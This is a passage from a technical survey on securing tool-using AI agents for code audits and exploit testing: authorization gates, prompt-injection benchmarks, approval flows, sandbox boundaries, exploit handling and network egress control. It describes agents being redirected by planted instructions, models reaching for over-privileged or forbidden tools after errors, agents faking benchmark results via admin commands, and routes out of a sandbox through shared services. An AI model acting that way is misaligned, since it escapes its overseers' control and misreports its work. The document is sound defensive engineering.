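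A gate that judges calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many allowed calls, so the policy above limits reports to one per job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found that how to limit the combined effect of many calls is one of the main unsolved problems. Detecting some harmful sequences requires a monitor that reads the whole run.

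### Where the policy comes from

A person or a program has to write the rules for these checks. Researchers have tried three approaches: explicit policy rules, permissions derived from the task, and fixed labels that apply to every task.

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses explicit rules about tool names and arguments and blocks any call that no rule allows. A person can write the rules, or a language model can draft them from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. The model can also propose changes during the run. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the current policy $P$ allows and $A(P')$ the set that a proposed policy $P'$ allows. A solver, which is a program that tests logical statements, checks whether

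$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A new policy takes effect at once if it allows nothing beyond the current one. Otherwise, the change needs approval. A planted instruction might trick the model into proposing wider access, but that change would still need approval.

In *AC4A*, by Sharma and Grossman (2026), a permission is a resource plus an action, and resources form a hierarchy. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days. When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the agent's permissions from that set and allows the call if nothing is left. If a call needs to read October and November but the agent can only read October, November is left and the call fails. In the audit, permission to read the refunds folder would cover every file in it. The method relies on the application to describe correctly what each call touches.

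PAuth, a system by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, derives permissions from the user's request. Each service receives the text of the request, and a language model translates it into the exact calls that the agent should make to that service. For example, when the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, the call to Chase should be a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. If Citi reports a balance of $400, in a signed message that the agent cannot alter, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. The user must decide whether to allow a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else.

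*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts access to the task, but one step at a time. Before deployment, the system lists the agent's tools and marks each as low-risk or high-risk. Tools that make lasting changes are high-risk by default. The agent gets all the low-risk tools when it proposes a step that only reads. For a high-risk step, it gets only the tools that the step needs, and a second model judges the call from a short summary of the task's progress. Hiding the agent's reasoning from this judge is a good idea, but the summary draws on tool results that an attacker may have written, so the attacker could still influence the judge.

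Under mandatory access control, administrators attach labels and rules to a system, and the programs inside it cannot change them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents in a system called SEAgent. SEAgent labels each source by how trustworthy it is and each tool by how sensitive it is, and tracks where information flows. One rule blocks every path from an unfiltered document database to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low". Another covers text passed on by untrusted agents.

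This approach suits the audit agent, which doesn't need sensitive tools after it reads untrusted code. It is harder to apply to the exploit agent, which acts on a report derived from that code, so a strict rule would stop it from running anything. The company could label commands inside the sandbox as low-sensitivity, but that label is accurate only if the sandbox contains their effects.

### What the experiments found

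Several of the experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that contain planted instructions meant to redirect them. Progent's tests also used ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, and SEAgent's tests used API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks.

| System | Test | Attack success, without and with the system | Completed work | False refusals and other costs |
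|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo; ASB | 39.9% to 1.0%; 70.3% to 3.9% | Roughly unchanged | 6% of policy changes needed approval |
| AC4A (Sharma and Grossman) | Two case studies, a simple game and a flight booking | No attack benchmark | Demonstrations only | The user grants each permission |
| PAuth (Sharma and colleagues) | 100 tasks and 634 off-task calls | None of the 634 calls went through without approval | 100 of 100 precisely worded tasks ran without approval | 29 of 100 tasks in their original wording needed approval |
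| AgenTRIM (Betser and colleagues) | 97 AgentDojo tasks, 629 versions with attacks | Below the unprotected agent and AgentDojo's four built-in defences | Above the unprotected agent | About 1.85 times the waiting time and twice the cost |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | AgentDojo for attacks; API-Bank for ordinary work | 39.14% to 0% | 72.97% to 68.29% of tool calls correct, on average | 0% of tasks with one or two tools, 5.13% with three or more |

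Progent's result is impressive partly because Shi and colleagues made the test hard by automatically approving every request for wider access, to imitate a careless user. The approval step, the most original part of the design, therefore did not help lower attack success to 1.0%. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which cut attack success to 2.5% without any later changes. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the changes, assuming the reviewer was careful.

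PAuth's perfect score on attacks is based on 634 calls that came from changing amounts, recipients and tools by hand, not from attackers trying to beat the system. The precise tasks were also unusually clear. Exact matching suits payments better than audits because a user knows in advance whom to pay, while the file an auditor needs next depends on what the last one contained.

SEAgent's average obscures a drop in correctness on tasks with two tools, from 74.39% to 50.00% in the same test. Correctness rose by about 2 percentage points on tasks with one tool and by about 11 on tasks with three or more. A separate version of the test found only two false refusals, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. This would fix the refusals, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant instructions there.

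Comparing these systems by their published scores is also risky because the scores come from different models and settings. *AgenTRIM* takes its rivals' results from their own papers. *Bounded Agents* (2026) made a fairer comparison by running its own system and Progent on the same model with handwritten policies. Neither system let an attack succeed. With either system, agents under attack completed 59% to 60% of banking tasks and 87% to 89% of office tasks. The quality of the policy probably matters more than which gate a company chooses.

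Benchmark scores for attack success can overstate or understate the harm done. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules for a gate and checks which harmful calls ran. With a Llama model on the messaging tasks, the benchmark reported 10.5% attack success, although no harmful call had gone through. On office tasks, deletions ordered by the attacker ran in nine cases that the benchmark's attack measure missed. In another case, the agent emailed passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* adds that "attack success" can mean either a badly drafted message or the loss of a company's customer records.

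The benchmarks consist mostly of everyday tasks that take a few tool calls. They are good evidence that a check outside the model can stop planted instructions, but weaker evidence about how often such a check would interrupt a code audit that reads hundreds of files. The payments company can measure this by running its policy on past audits in a mode that records refusals without enforcing them.

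### Whether models limit themselves

Checks on each tool call would matter less if models chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which tools models chose in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, and all six could complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection.

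Of the 11 models, six used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors greatly increased the use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

This pattern is a bad fit for exploit work, which consists largely of failed attempts. It also resembles the "persistence" that Anthropic found in its own models. A harness can make the pattern less likely by retrying dropped connections itself, so that the model sees fewer errors. It can also leave out the powerful tools.

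Training against harmful requests did not reliably reduce needless use of powerful tools. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a benchmark of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of needless use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at needless use worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.02%. Prompt instructions also helped, but less after several failed tool calls.

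*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed to draw them towards a forbidden tool. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to issue a $5,000 refund. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. With a prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest, the rates were 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a proxy hid the forbidden tools and checked each call again, the rate was zero by design.

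The test exaggerates the danger by forcing the models to call a tool. In a follow-up, Uppala let them choose whether to call one and made 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only a prompt to restrain it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99 of them, while the other two models still called a tool most of the time. Compared with the prompt alone, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate on permitted tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

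Determined attackers get much higher rates. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks against each of four models in two types of agent. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that decide one step at a time and 79.05% against agents that first write a plan. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. A low rate of needless access in ordinary use, like GPT-5.2's, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under attack. The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, so the exact percentages will have changed, but even a 1% rate would justify a gate because it adds up over thousands of runs.

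### When a person has to approve

Asking a person to approve every call is rarely a lasting safeguard. Sharma and colleagues point out that users cannot realistically check a stream of low-level calls, so they turn on automatic approval. In the paper's benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks took at least three calls and 26 took at least five. Users approving these calls would also have to check intermediate values they had never asked about.

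The approval burden is much worse for audits. If each of the payments company's 2,000 yearly audits makes 150 tool calls, someone would have to approve 300,000 calls a year, which would take 833 hours at ten seconds each. A reviewer who has approved the last 5,000 file reads will probably approve the next call without reading it.

It is better to ask a person for approval only when an agent needs something outside its policy. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 94% of policy changes added no new access and took effect without approval. In the payments company's policy, only `read_settings` requires a person's approval. If one audit in 20 uses it once, the engineer on duty gets 100 requests a year and has time to read each one.

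The request itself has to be trustworthy. Millstone and colleagues hold the call in a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and refuse it if no decision arrives in time. They also argue that an approval must cover one exact call. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless request and then change the arguments. Their experiment did not test long-lasting human approvals, so the evidence for this part of the design is weaker than for the rest. The engineer should also see the call itself, not just the agent's explanation, because an attacker may have influenced the explanation.

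Vague tasks create a different problem, since nobody can tell which calls are necessary. Sharma and Grossman imagine a user who asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes other events to make room. "Check whether the refund bug is real" is just as unclear, because it could mean rereading the code or building an exploit, which require very different access. The 29 PAuth tasks that needed approval were also unclear, with details missing or left in another file.

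The payments company can replace such requests with a form that specifies the code version, the component, whether the agent may run anything, and where the result goes. The form cannot list every file an audit will need, so it should name an area of the code instead. This gives the agent somewhat more access than it needs, but reading a few irrelevant files in a snapshot without secrets is a small risk.

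### Why a gate cannot replace a sandbox

Gates work well when each tool does one thing. For example, `read_file` takes a path, and a few lines of code can check whether the path is inside the snapshot. But a shell command can be an entire program, so a single permission to use a shell covers many actions, including reading and changing files, starting other programs and opening network connections.

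Inspecting commands before they run gives limited protection. Even if the gate allows only the command that runs the project's tests, that command executes whatever code the tests contain, and the agent or an outside contributor may have written that code. RuboCop ran the researchers' code on CodeRabbit's server in much the same way. A more sophisticated gate can't solve the problem in general, because Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no checker can predict what every program will do.

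A gate can also check only the calls that pass through it. Shi and colleagues note that Progent's proxy version doesn't intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Once a command is running, the gate can't check the individual files and connections that the command opens.

The audit agent avoids this issue because it has no shell. The exploit agent needs one to compile code, attach a debugger and try again. Its gate should let it run any command inside the sandbox and check only what crosses the boundary, such as the audit report going in and the one result file coming out. The harm those commands can do then depends on how well the sandbox contains them.

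## Running exploits in a disposable sandbox

The payments company lets its exploit agent run any command inside the sandbox, so some command will eventually crash the test server, corrupt it or take it over. This does little harm if the company creates the sandbox for a single job and destroys it afterwards. A program that the agent cannot reach should decide whether the exploit worked.

### One exploit attempt from start to finish

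The audit agent has reported that a malformed refund file might corrupt the memory of the service that reads it. An engineer approves an exploit job for this report, and the job runs as follows.

1. A build program compiles the refund service from the reported version of the code, with production's compiler settings and libraries. It adds 500 invented customers and replaces every password and key with a dummy that opens nothing. It saves the result as a snapshot, a frozen copy that it can restore at any time.
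2. The job system starts two new virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. One is the agent's workspace, with a compiler and every library it needs already installed. The other is a practice target restored from the snapshot.
3. The agent writes a proof of concept, sends it to the practice target, studies the crash with a debugger and tries again. It may change anything on the practice target, and the job system restores the snapshot whenever the agent breaks it. The job stops after six hours or $200 of model use.
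4. When the agent has a working exploit, it submits one refund file. The harness copies the file out and shuts down the workspace, so the agent can't affect the remaining steps.
5. A separate program, the checker, restores a new target from the snapshot. It generates a random value and puts it where only code running inside the refund service could read it. It then sends the agent's file. If the service's reply contains the random value, the exploit worked. The checker also sends an ordinary refund file to another new target, to make sure that the service doesn't reveal the value to everyone.
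6. An export program releases the refund file, the checker's result and a report with fixed fields. It rejects everything else.
7. The job system deletes all the virtual machines and their disks. The logs survive because the company stores them on a different machine.

The dummy secrets also help detect leaks. Each one is unique to its job, so if it turns up in a report or network traffic, the company knows which sandbox it came from.

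Deleting the machines is safer than cleaning them, because a successful exploit could have changed any program on the target, including those a cleanup script would use.

### Why the agent, target and checker are separate

Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a common design for such security tests, with a sandboxed target, a set of tools and a grader. Keeping these parts on separate machines prevents several problems.

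An agent can change the target by accident, as happened with some of the public PHP exploits. It might switch off a memory protection early on to make debugging easier, then build an exploit that works only without that protection. Restoring the snapshot before the final test undoes these changes.

A successful exploit also takes control of the target. If the harness ran on the same machine as the target, the exploit could read whatever the harness keeps there, such as the model's API key, and stop the harness from recording what happened.

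The checker can't trust anything the target reports about itself, because the exploit may control the target by then, so a log entry recording success would prove nothing. The random value is better evidence because it didn't exist while the agent was working, so the agent couldn't have written it into the file in advance. The checker should only compare the reply with the expected value, because opening or interpreting the reply could let a hostile target attack the checker too.

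### Comparing the boundaries

A sandbox's strength depends mostly on how much it shares with its host, the machine it runs on. Every program relies on a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A program uses the kernel through system calls, such as one to open a file.

A restricted process is an ordinary program limited to certain system calls. A container adds its own view of files, processes and the network, but the code inside still uses the host's kernel. A user-space kernel runs as an ordinary program on the host and handles the sandboxed code's system calls itself. The best-known example is gVisor, which Google uses for some of its cloud services. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host. Firecracker is Amazon's program for running small virtual machines that start quickly.

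The table's container and gVisor figures come from *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), and its Firecracker figures come from *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020).

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What would break it | Start-up time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, plus any files and services the rules allow | A flaw in a permitted system call, or a gap in the rules | Nothing extra to start | Close to normal |
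| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw that the container can reach, or a configuration mistake | 1.014 s to create and remove | A simple system call takes 0.29 µs, against 0.22 µs without a container |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The processor and a small part of the kernel (55 system calls in 2019) | Usually, flaws in both gVisor and the host's kernel; a processor flaw can also leak data | 1.117 s to create and remove | Computation at normal speed; system calls at least 2.2 times slower than in a container |
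| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The processor, the kernel's virtualization code and the Firecracker program | A flaw in the virtualization code or Firecracker; a processor flaw can also leak data | Under 0.125 s until the application starts | Little processor cost; about 13,000 small disk reads a second, against 340,000 on the bare machine |
| Separate hardware | Only the network and the systems that manage the machines | A flaw in those systems, or changes to built-in software that survive a wipe | Slowest, because a whole machine must restart and be wiped | Normal |

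The two studies measured start-up differently, so their times don't show that a virtual machine starts faster than a container. Young and colleagues created and removed containers through Docker, the most widely used container software, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its own tests to Docker. Agache and colleagues didn't use Docker and ran a stripped-down kernel; Ubuntu's standard kernel took another 0.9 seconds. Even in a job that restarts its target 400 times, starting the small kernel would take only about 50 seconds in total, or about seven minutes with Ubuntu's, plus the refund service's own start-up time.

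gVisor has become faster in some respects since 2019. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) announced a method of intercepting system calls that is faster than one of the two Young and colleagues tested. The worst case used to be opening and closing a file outside the sandbox, which took 518 microseconds, compared with 2.4 in a container. A build that opened 10,000 such files would have lost about five seconds, an acceptable delay for an exploit job. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that make heavy use of disks or the network are still likely to slow down, while those that mostly compute should slow down little or not at all.

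### Why an ordinary container is a weak choice

Containers work well for software that a company trusts, but an exploit agent's code is meant to find flaws, and a container gives it direct access to the host's kernel, a very large program with over 300 system calls. gVisor's introduction to its security says this leaves the code "only one system call away from host compromise".

A company can block the system calls that a container doesn't need, which is practical when the program inside behaves predictably. According to Agache and colleagues, a trivial Linux program makes 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An exploit agent compiles code, runs debuggers and tries unusual inputs, so nobody can predict which calls it will need. A strict filter would break its tools, so the filter would have to be loose enough to leave most of the kernel exposed.

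An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor's inner kernel only gains control of a heavily restricted program on the host. To go further, the attacker would also need a flaw in the host's kernel, which shares no code with gVisor. However, code in the sandbox can't use any kernel feature that gVisor hasn't reimplemented. gVisor also manages memory differently from Linux, so an exploit that depends on the exact memory layout may behave differently inside it.

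Firecracker gives the sandbox a real Linux kernel. Its developers assumed that an attacker would take over that kernel, so they kept the layer beneath it small. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and emulates only a few devices, while QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, has more than 1.4 million lines and emulates over 40. A second barrier, the jailer, limits Firecracker to 24 system calls and 30 device commands in case an attacker breaks out of the virtual machine and into the Firecracker program.

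The payments company needs a real kernel for realistic tests, so small virtual machines suit it best. But it shouldn't reuse them between jobs the way Amazon's Lambda service does. Lambda keeps a virtual machine for up to 12 hours to handle calls to the same customer's function, and data left in memory by one call is still there for the next. Reuse saves time for Lambda's customers, but in exploit work it could let one job tamper with another.

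Virtual machines on one host also share a processor, and some attacks infer secrets from how long its operations take. Agache and colleagues recommend several defences, such as preventing two programs from using the same processor core at once. The company can avoid most of the danger by keeping exploit sandboxes off any machine that holds real secrets. An agent testing a flaw in the kernel, the virtualization software or the processor should have separate hardware, because the sandbox relies on the component under attack to contain the agent.

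Even a perfect boundary around the machine doesn't secure the network. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that an attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox if a service they can reach has an exploitable flaw.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and the resources they needed to build software, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

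The systems had to support each discovery with a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Unlike a full exploit, this input doesn't have to give anyone control of the program. *AIxCC finals* (2025), by second-place team Trail of Bits, calls these proofs the foundation of the scoring because they show that someone can trigger the flaw.

The organizers controlled the tests. A proof had to expose a flaw in the project, not in the test program that fed it input, and patches could not alter the tests. Wrong submissions also lowered a team's score. A system lost 6% of its points on a project if half of its submissions there were right, and 13% if 40% were right. Theori, a security company, came third but would have finished second without these penalties.

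Together the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The cost was about $152 per successful result.

The final also exposed weaknesses in how teams managed their sandboxes. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, produced about a terabyte of compiled files. Zhang and colleagues think this probably filled the disks of two systems that scored few or no points afterwards. They also found that during the third phase, Theori's system was still reporting work on projects from the first, apparently because it had not cleaned up old jobs. Team Atlanta, the winner, gave each project separate computing resources, so a crash on one did not stop the others.

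An independent checker can still reject a valid exploit. One flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only the second time the program ran. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but some teams tested theirs once and threw away valid proofs. The payments company's checker should therefore send the same file to one target repeatedly before restoring the snapshot, in case earlier attempts leave something behind that later ones need. It should also repeat the test on new targets, because some exploits depend on chance. If an exploit works on 2% of fresh starts, one test would usually miss it, but 100 independent tests would have a probability of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of catching it.

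A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran two general patching agents on the competition's flaws, and experts judged 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Many of these patches stopped the crash without removing the underlying fault, so an engineer should still read a patch even when the exploit no longer works in testing.

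All seven teams published their systems, but the systems depended on cloud infrastructure that the organizers shut down after the final. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs such systems on a single machine. Each system gets its own containers, network, processor cores, memory limit and model budget. The systems cannot contact each other directly and can exchange only certain types of file, such as proofs and patches, through a separate program. To test a patch, another program restores a snapshot of the compiled project, applies the patch, runs the proof again and then runs the project's own tests. Chin and colleagues moved the winning system to this framework and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects.

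OSS-CRS separates the systems with Docker containers, which is enough for them to share a machine and for their results to be compared fairly. For code written to attack its surroundings, the payments company should run the containers inside a virtual machine, which keeps the convenience of containers but makes the virtual machine the main barrier.

### Smart-contract exploits on a copied blockchain

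A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Smart contracts often hold money, and a flaw in one can let a stranger take it. They are convenient for testing exploits because anyone can run a private copy of the blockchain, in which the money is worthless.

SCONE-bench, by Xiao, Killian and colleagues in a project with Anthropic, uses 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the benchmark starts a Docker container and copies the blockchain's state at a chosen moment. The agent gets the contract's source code, a command shell, a file editor and 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's currency, and has 60 minutes to write an exploit script. The benchmark then runs the script and counts it as a success if the agent's balance grows by at least 0.1 units, a threshold that excludes trivial gains.

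Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. Some of these attacks were public before the models' training data ended, so the models may have reproduced them from that data. Of the contracts attacked later, three models exploited 19, or about 56%, with simulated thefts worth up to $4.6 million.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark built with the investment firm Paradigm from 117 flaws in 40 security audits. Its exploit tasks also run on a private blockchain, but this one starts with only the contracts under test. OpenAI took more precautions against cheating. Private test blockchains accept administrative commands that no real blockchain would, such as setting an account's balance, and an agent could use these commands to fake a theft. The harness blocks unsafe commands and repeats the agent's transactions in a separate grading container. GPT-5.3-Codex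 scored 71.0% on these tasks in February 2026, while GPT-5, released six months earlier, scored 33.3%.

The design still depends on correct reference answers. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, disputed several flaws that EVMbench treats as real. In one case, the proof of concept read a balance halfway through a transaction, before the contract had finished its accounting. OpenZeppelin argues that the contract would make such a theft fail at the end and reverse every step. A checker should therefore examine the final state, as SCONE-bench does with the agent's balance.

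In both benchmarks the exploit is a set of blockchain transactions, which can't attack the host's kernel. But SCONE-bench's agent also has a shell, where it can run code that attacks the kernel. The choice of sandbox boundary should depend on everything the agent can run, which is usually much more than the exploit.

### When the copy differs from the live system

Some exploits will work on the payments company's test copy but fail in production, or the reverse. This is the most serious objection to testing in a sandbox, and the benchmarks give it some support. OpenAI acknowledges that EVMbench's clean blockchain sometimes needs simplified stand-ins for contracts on the real one, and that it can't test attacks that depend on precise timing.

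In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran a more realistic test using 22 attacks from after mid-February 2026. They copied the real blockchain's state just before each attack, and five agents tried to exploit each flaw. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent in a separate detection test found 65% of the flaws. The best reported score on EVMbench was 72.2%.

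This gap doesn't cleanly measure the difference between a copy and a live system, because Peng and colleagues also changed the flaws and gave the agents no hints when they used real blockchain data. SCONE-bench copies real data too, and its agents succeeded on more than half of the recent attacks. However, those agents started with plenty of money and had several tries at each contract, which makes success easier. The models Peng and colleagues tested are also several generations old now.

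Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence that a copy can reveal real danger. They ran two models on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and each model found two new exploitable flaws. An attacker independently exploited one of these flaws four days after its discovery and took about $1,000. The researchers had never touched the live contract. However, blockchains are unusually easy to copy because their data is public and the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. A payment service is harder to copy because it has private data, changing traffic and connections to banks.

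The company can reduce the differences between the test copy and production by building both with the same automated process. It should also run two versions of the final test, one to check whether the flaw is real and one to check whether an attacker can use it in production. For the first, it can compile the service with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. This catches faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, but the company has to choose the right sanitizer. In the AI Cyber Challenge, several teams included the sanitizer that could detect a particular arithmetic error, but only one team handled the flaw correctly. For the second, the checker runs the exploit on an ordinary build with all of production's protections switched on.

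If only the sanitizer test succeeds, the company should still fix the flaw. The exploit may have failed on the ordinary build because of a detail such as memory layout, which a more skilled attacker could work around. If the exploit succeeds on the ordinary build, an engineer can compare the copy's version and settings with those of production. This is usually enough to decide how urgent the fix is without running a working attack against a system that handles real money.

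Sandbox tests will leave some doubt about which flaws are exploitable, especially those that need heavy traffic or a response from a real bank. The company can replay recorded traffic patterns with invented payments, or use a bank's test service. If neither settles the question, it should assume the flaw is exploitable. Fixing a harmless bug takes some engineering time, but running an exploit in production could corrupt customers' records even if the test goes as planned.

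### Handling the finished exploit

A working exploit stays dangerous after the sandbox is deleted, and for longer than many companies expect. In a June 2026 article, Anthropic notes that much real-world harm comes from public flaws that some device owners have not patched. The payments company can update its own servers in a day, but if the flaw is in an open-source library, thousands of other organizations may take months to patch it.

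Few people need the exploit. The payments company could give access only to the engineer fixing the flaw and one member of the security team, encrypt the file, and record every time someone opens it. Everyone else can work from the report, which describes the flaw and its severity without including the exploit.

The agent's transcript contains every draft of the exported file, and crash records, backups and the model provider's logs may contain parts of it. The access rules for that file should cover all of these too. Before running the first job, the company should ask what the provider stores and for how long, because it can't delete records from the provider's servers afterwards.

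A reasonable rule is to keep the full exploit until every affected server has the fix and the checker has confirmed that the attack no longer works. The company can then delete it and keep a smaller file that triggers the fault without taking control of anything. Developers can run this file whenever they change the code to check that the flaw hasn't returned. If the library is open source, they should not publish the file with the patch, because it would show attackers where to look while other users are still updating.

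If the refund flaw is in an open-source library, the company should report it to the maintainers through the project's private security address, and include the affected version, the smaller file, instructions for reproducing the crash and, if possible, a patch. Chin and colleagues describe two cases in which reporters did less. The curl project stopped offering rewards for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, and the maintainers of FFmpeg, a video tool, criticized Google for sending valid reports without fixes.

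The company should send the full exploit only if the maintainers ask for it, and only through an encrypted channel. They may have a good reason to ask, as PHP's long-unfixed bug shows. The company could demonstrate the exploit on a video call instead, though maintainers who want to study it will need a copy. The two sides should also agree on a publication date and on what to do if someone starts exploiting the flaw before then.

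When reports cover many projects, a specialist can coordinate them. Zhang and colleagues counted 25 previously unknown flaws that the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found in ten projects. The security company Kudu Dynamics coordinated disclosure of the flaws with two organizations that work on open-source security.

Sometimes the developers of vulnerable code don't reply or can't be found. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of one vulnerable contract and got no answer. While they were arranging a rescue with a volunteer security group, an anonymous person moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The researchers couldn't find any contact for the contract that an attacker later robbed. If the refund library's maintainers don't reply, the payments company can still protect its customers by patching its copy of the library or refusing the type of file that triggers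 the flaw.

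## Network access and shared services around the sandbox

A virtual machine can keep an exploit off its host, but the code inside can still use any network connection the payments company leaves open. The company's exploit agent needs only two connections, one to the harness, which sends it commands and collects the output, and one to the test target. Any further connection gives data another way to leave and gives the agent another system to attack.

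### Egress control in four steps

Egress control starts with a firewall that refuses all traffic. The firewall has to be outside the virtual machine, because an agent that takes control of the machine's operating system can change any rule stored there. It should cover internal addresses as well as public ones, since companies often protect their internal services less carefully. It should also block two kinds of traffic that are easy to overlook and that an exploit sandbox doesn't need. One is the query a program sends to look up a name such as example.com, which may travel to servers outside the company and can carry data in the name itself. The other is a request to the special internal address where cloud machines can usually get their own credentials.

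The company then adds the permitted destinations, each limited to one machine, one service and one direction. At the payments company, the harness may open a connection to the agent's workspace, and the workspace may open a connection to the refund service on the practice target. Because the harness opens the connection to the workspace, the workspace never needs permission to contact the harness's machine. A permitted destination can still allow more than it appears to, as Anthropic's API did for Claude's sandbox.

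If an agent needs an outside resource, such as a documentation site, its requests should go through a proxy. A firewall mostly filters traffic by destination, while a proxy can inspect the request itself. It can allow downloads but block uploads, limit the amount of data, and block links to unapproved sites. To inspect encrypted requests, it has to decrypt them, then encrypt them again before passing them on. The proxy should also look up domain names itself, so the sandbox doesn't need a name server.

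OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in ChatGPT, which can run code in a container. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, the developer Willison (2026) found that the container blocked web requests from users' code but let package managers download software through internal proxies. Such proxies are useful, but they are also internet-connected programs that accept requests from untrusted code.

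The company logs every connection, including refused ones, with the job's number, and stores the log where no sandbox can change it. A refused connection means more here than on an ordinary office network because an exploit sandbox has only two permitted connections. An attempt to open a third suggests either a configuration mistake or an agent looking for a way out of the sandbox.

### Why "no internet access" is a claim about every path

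A firewall rule can stop a sandbox from contacting the internet directly, but the agent may still reach the internet by making another system send the request.

Suppose the payments company stops installing libraries in advance and lets the exploit agent fetch them from a package mirror. A graph can show what this changes. Its nodes are the five systems in the example: the sandbox (S), the test target (T), the package mirror (M), a log store (L) and the internet (I). An arrow from one system to another means the first can send requests that the second acts on.

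| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Test target | Send refund files |
| Sandbox | Package mirror | Install libraries |
| Sandbox | Log store | Save the agent's output |
| Package mirror | Log store | Record which libraries each job requested |
| Package mirror | Internet | Download new libraries |

There is no arrow from the sandbox to the internet. Let $A_{XY}$ be 1 if there is an arrow from X to Y and 0 if there isn't. The number of two-step paths from the sandbox to the internet is then

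$$A_{ST}A_{TI} + A_{SM}A_{MI} + A_{SL}A_{LI} = (1 \times 0) + (1 \times 1) + (1 \times 0) = 1$$

The only path runs through the mirror. In a bigger network, a reviewer can find longer paths by marking every system the sandbox can contact, then every system those can contact, and so on until there is nothing new to mark. If the internet ends up marked, the sandbox is cut off from it only as long as the software along the path works as intended.

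In normal use, the mirror only downloads packages from a few approved sites. The agent can use the mirror's connection for something else only if a feature or flaw lets it choose what the mirror requests. It is safer for the company to assume that such a flaw exists than to estimate how likely it is, because an exploit agent is built to find flaws in software that accepts its input. On that assumption, the agent's authority over the network extends to all the marked systems, far beyond its permissions.

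Removing either arrow breaks the path. The company can remove the arrow from the sandbox to the mirror by installing libraries before the run, as it did in its original design. Or it can remove the arrow from the mirror to the internet and have a separate program fill the mirror in advance. The second option protects every sandbox at once, but the sandboxes still share the mirror. If they can write to it, an agent in one sandbox can leave a file for an agent in another. The mirror should therefore be read-only to the sandboxes, or each job should have its own copy.

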